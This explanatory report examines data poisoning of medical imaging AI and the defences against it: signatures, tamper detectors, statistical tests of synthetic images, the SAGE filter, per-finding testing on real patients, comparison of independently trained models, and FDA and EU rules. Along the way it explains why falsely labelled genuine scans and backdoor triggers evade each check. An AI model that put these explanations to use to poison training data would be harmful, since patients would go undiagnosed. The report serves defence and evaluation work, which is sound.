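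The lack of reported cases is informative only if an attack would probably have come to light. Suppose there have been k attacks, each with an independent probability d of becoming public by now. The probability that none has become public is

(1 − d)^k.

If each attack had a 50% chance of being discovered (d = 0.5), five attacks would all stay hidden only 3% of the time. If that chance were 5% (d = 0.05), all five would stay hidden 77% of the time, and 50 attacks would all stay hidden 8% of the time.

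The chance of detection, d, is probably low. Abtahi points out that a model that misses disease mainly in one group of patients may seem to reflect known health inequalities, and that privacy rules discourage the comparisons between patients that could expose an attack. The accidental cases also suggest that contamination is hard to detect. Researchers trained a model on photographs of celebrities without noticing, and the duplicates in the brain tumour collection barely affected test scores.

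The best evidence that poisoning is rare is that criminals have had plenty of opportunities to do it. *Navigating the unseen peril* reports that 133 million US health records were exposed, stolen or leaked in 2023, up from 51.9 million in 2022. Many attackers evidently reach hospital data, and theft and extortion offer them a quicker profit than poisoning a model. But those crimes are also more likely to be discovered, because an extortionist has to contact the hospital, while someone who poisons a model has no reason to tell anyone.

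## Can contamination be detected or its damage limited?

Developers can catch some contamination before training by checking where scans came from and screening them for signs of tampering. After training, they can test the model on real patients and watch for unexpected errors. These checks work best against fakes from familiar generators and broad losses of accuracy. A genuine scan with a false label can pass every image check, and testing on patients can miss a backdoor in the model. Researchers developed many of the methods on everyday photographs or images openly labelled as synthetic, so we know little about how well they work against mislabelled fake disease.

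### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature can show whether a scan has changed since the scanner made it. The scanner computes a short code from the pixels and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the image. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so a scan with a nodule added later would fail the check. RSNA recommends attaching signatures automatically when an image is captured and linking them to the technologist who took it. It also recommends invisible watermarks, which hide ownership or identity data in the image.

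Mirsky and colleagues intercepted a scan on its way through a hospital's network, and a digital signature from the scanner would have exposed any change they made there. But existing archives contain many unsigned scans, so a missing signature doesn't mean that a scan is fake. Cropping and rescaling also change the pixels, so each processed copy would need a new signature from someone the developer trusts.

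Digital signatures on scans don't stop an insider from submitting a genuine scan of a lung cancer labelled "healthy", because the scan itself is authentic. If the hospital also signed its labels, a developer could trace a false label to whoever supplied it, but would need another way to discover that it was false.

Developers can also look for marks that identify an image as generated. The law firm Cooley reports that EU rules have required new AI systems to label generated content in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and that older systems had until 2 December to comply. These labels could help a developer find fakes that someone added by accident, but an attacker would use a generator that doesn't add them.

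Records of where scans came from are most useful once someone has found a problem. If an audit reveals fakes from one contributor, a developer with good records can remove everything from that contributor and retrain the model. Kirchhoff and colleagues found that most published collections of scans lack such records.

### Detecting inserted lesions

Radiologists miss many fakes even when warned, so researchers have trained software to look for traces of tampering. *M3DSYNTH* (2023) provides 8,577 altered lung CT scans for this purpose. It uses CT-GAN, a CycleGAN and a diffusion model to add or remove large nodules, usually by enlarging a small nodule or shrinking a large one.

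A detector trained on generated images of everyday subjects was 44.5% to 52.0% accurate on these scans, about the same as guessing (50%). After retraining on scans from one of the three generators, it was 91.6% to 97.7% accurate on scans from the other two, but in that test the researchers specified which area it should examine.

They then tested six detectors on whole scans without giving the location. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of untouched scans, and measured how many altered scans it caught.

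| Detector | Altered scans caught, same generator in training and testing | Altered scans caught, different generators |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 99.4–100% | 89.1–99.9% |
| ManTraNet | 99.7–100% | 87.3–100% |
| MVSS-Net | 95.8–99.3% | 67.4–97.9% |
| Xception | 96.9–99.8% | 37.8–97.7% |
| U-Net | 93.1–96.8% | 29.2–91.1% |
| HP-FCN | 33.6–52.0% | 28.9–51.4% |

All six detectors did worst when trained on scans from the diffusion model and tested on scans from the CycleGAN. At the usual threshold of 0.5, ManTraNet's accuracy was only 53% to 57%, so a developer would have to calibrate the threshold on scans known to be genuine.

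The results across generators may be too optimistic. The same software rescaled the tissue for all three generators and blended their output back into the scans, so the detectors may have learned traces of that shared processing. An attacker using different software might not leave those traces. The untouched scans also came from a single collection, so a detector could raise more false alarms on scans from other hospitals.

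Even an imperfect detector can limit the damage. Suppose a training set has 10,000 real scans, 100 of them with nodules, and 100 more scans with perfect fake nodules labelled "healthy". Half the nodule-like scans then have false labels. If a detector catches 89% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real scans, removing the flagged scans leaves 11 fakes and about 99 real nodules, so the share with false labels falls from 50% to 10%. A detector with the same false-positive rate that catches only 38% of the fakes leaves 62 of them, for a share of 39%. Both detectors also remove about 100 real scans.

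### Statistical tests of synthetic image sets

A developer who knowingly uses synthetic scans can compare the whole set with real ones using ScoreCard, a free toolkit that Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Fidelity*. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the paper does not represent the agency's official position.

One ScoreCard measure tests whether synthetic images cover the same range as real ones. The software reduces each image to two numbers and plots it as a point. It draws one outline around the real points and another around the synthetic ones, then divides the area where the outlines overlap by the total area they cover. Compared with mammograms from US patients, 5,000 images from a diffusion model trained on Swedish patients scored 0.76, and 5,000 from a GAN trained on Vietnamese patients scored 0.41.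 The GAN's lower score may mean that its images were less varied, or it may reflect differences between the patients.

ScoreCard also measures the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule about anatomy or appearance. In a demonstration on 160 synthetic microscope images, about 1–5% fell outside the range of the real images on individual features. The records accompanying the synthetic images lacked 44% of the expected information, compared with 12% for the real images.

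Kahaki and colleagues do not set a passing score, because the right one depends on the type of scan and its use. They are still studying whether the scores predict how well a diagnostic model will perform. *A knowledge-based method for detecting network-induce​d shape artifacts in synthetic images* (Deshpande, Lago and colleagues, 2026) describes related software that checks images one at a time and flags anatomically unrealistic ones, whichever generator made them.

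Another test, from a team led by Virginia Tech, is meant to check whether a clinical trial of an imaging device would reach the same conclusions on synthetic patients as on real people, not to find planted images. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that the team compared synthetic mammograms with real patients' data at different radiation doses.

Tests that evaluate a set of images as a whole are a poor way to find a few fakes among real scans. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are fake, and the fakes are brighter than real scans by one standard deviation, a large difference. They raise the average brightness of the set by only 0.01 standard deviations. The average of 10,000 real scans would vary by about that much from sample to sample. These tests also compare images without checking diagnoses, so a realistic set with false labels could score very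 well.

### Looking for false labels and altered images

Smutny (2025) tried to detect false labels with GAN discriminators, each trained on real examples of one handwritten digit. An image that doesn't resemble the digit on its label should get a low score. This worked for most digits, but the discriminator trained on 4s gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to real 4s. Benign and malignant lesions can look at least as alike as those digits do.

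A developer who has already found some poisoned images can use them to look for more. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on the CIFAR-10 collection of photographs. They started with just 22 checked images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A neural network trained on other photographs measures the similarity, s, between each remaining image and the 22 checked ones. The image's poison score is

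score = (sum of e^(τs) over the checked poisons) / (sum of e^(τs) over all checked images),

where a larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The software removes every image that scores 0.5 or more. For example, suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean photographs. Each poison then counts e^3.9, or about 49, times as much as each clean photograph. The score is 98.8/118.8, or 0.83, and the software removes the image.

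In tests of three attacks aimed at a single photograph, SAGE removed at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, along with about 270 to 510 clean images. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. EPIC, an older method, discarded about 40% of the training set in some of the same tests but found only about 60 of the 500 poisons. SAGE was less effective against four backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs, SAGE found only about half the poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

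These attacks made slight changes to correctly labelled photographs, so the results don't show how well SAGE would find fake lesions with false labels. Han and colleagues warn that SAGE may do worse on medical images. It also needs confirmed poisons to start from, which a hospital that has never found any won't have.

The choice of clean examples could be a problem for rare diseases. When Han and colleagues chose the same number of clean photographs from each class, the software wrongly removed about 200 clean images. When they chose the photographs at random, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200. If a hospital's checked set contained no example of a rare tumour, the software might discard many real images of that tumour, leaving fewer correct labels to counteract any fakes it missed.

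### Testing each finding on real patients

The test set should consist of real patients whose diagnoses don't depend on the suspect labels. Otherwise, a model could score well by repeating false labels. Biopsies or follow-up scans could confirm the diagnoses.

The developer should also score each finding separately. Contamination can seriously lower a model's sensitivity to a rare finding, such as one that 1% of patients have, with little effect on its overall score.

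| Result on 10,000 test patients | Before contamination | After contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the rare finding, read correctly | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| All other patients, read correctly | 9,410 of 9,900 | 9,410 of 9,900 |
| Sensitivity for the rare finding | 90% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.7% |

The model misses four times as many patients with the rare finding, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy could easily differ that much by chance between two samples of 10,000 patients. But the drop in sensitivity is about five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

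A test set needs enough patients with each finding for this to work. With only ten such patients, a drop from nine detected to six would be less than two standard errors. An attacker may have targeted patients of just one age group, sex or hospital, but splitting the patients to check for this makes the groups smaller still. For a rare disease, a developer may have to collect test cases from several hospitals.

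The developer also needs a baseline for comparison. A sensitivity of 60% is alarming if the previous version reached 90%, but in a first model it may suggest only that the finding is hard to see. If records show which contributor supplied each scan, the developer could also retrain the model without one contributor's scans and see whether sensitivity improves, though checking 50 hospitals this way would take 50 training runs.

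### Why a backdoor passes the test

Testing a model separately on each finding reveals general damage because the test set includes ordinary patients with that finding. It misses a backdoor if no test scan contains the trigger, because the backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on every finding and in every patient group.

A developer who suspects a particular trigger can test for it. For example, adding pen marks to photographs of benign moles would show whether the marks change the diagnosis. But a trigger could be a faint texture or a slight change in brightness, and no one can test every possibility. An attack that targets a single scan is just as hard to find unless that scan is in the test set.

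### Comparing independently trained models

Once a model is in use, a hospital can run other models alongside it and look for disagreements. Abtahi proposes this as a defence against poisoning, based on a framework called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). For a radiology model, the hospital would compare the current version with the previous two and with models from other companies. It would measure how often the models normally disagree. Radiologists would then investigate any unusual rise in disagreement, especially one concentrated in one group of patients.

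Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and two models normally disagree on 4% of them. One model is then poisoned and misses 300 more cases of a rare finding each year, all of which the other still detects. Disagreements rise from 4,000 a year to 4,300. That is 25 more a month on top of about 333, a number that already varies by about 18 from chance alone. The problem could take many months to show up in the total. It would show up sooner if the hospital counted disagreements only on scans where at least one model reports the finding.

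Comparing models can reveal contamination only if they haven't learned the same error. Models from different companies may have trained on copies of the same public scans, and a hospital's older versions may have trained on the same contaminated archive. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong, and models can disagree because one of them has improved. An attacker who uses a backdoor on a single patient may cause only one disagreement among thousands.

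Abtahi calls the proposed MEDLEY set-ups "unvalidated". Nobody has measured their cost, how many false alarms they would raise, or whether doctors would start to ignore the alarms.

Abtahi also recommends models whose output people can check against anatomy. One system for analysing smiles first locates 13 points on the face and teeth, so a poisoned version might place a point where it is anatomically impossible. Such a check would be little help with a missed lung tumour, because a report of healthy lungs is anatomically plausible.

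### What regulators ask for

The US FDA's advice on data poisoning is still a draft. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, noted in October 2026 that the January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should address, but is not a requirement. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower priorities. The agency issued final guidance on general device security in February 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes its recommendations as non-binding.

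Manufacturers may have to answer questions about poisoning. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions from the FDA about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of these questions concerned products that don't connect to the internet.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under the same paragraph, systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits a hacker better than an employee whose job includes adding scans. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults, and might apply to accidental contamination.

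The article doesn't specify which tests a manufacturer must run, and Abtahi criticises the EU and the FDA for not requiring tests against deliberate attacks. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared as of October 2026, and it covers quality management.

For AI in medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Cooley reports that the amendments that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026. If a model was lawfully on the market before the deadline, manufacturers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless they significantly change its design.
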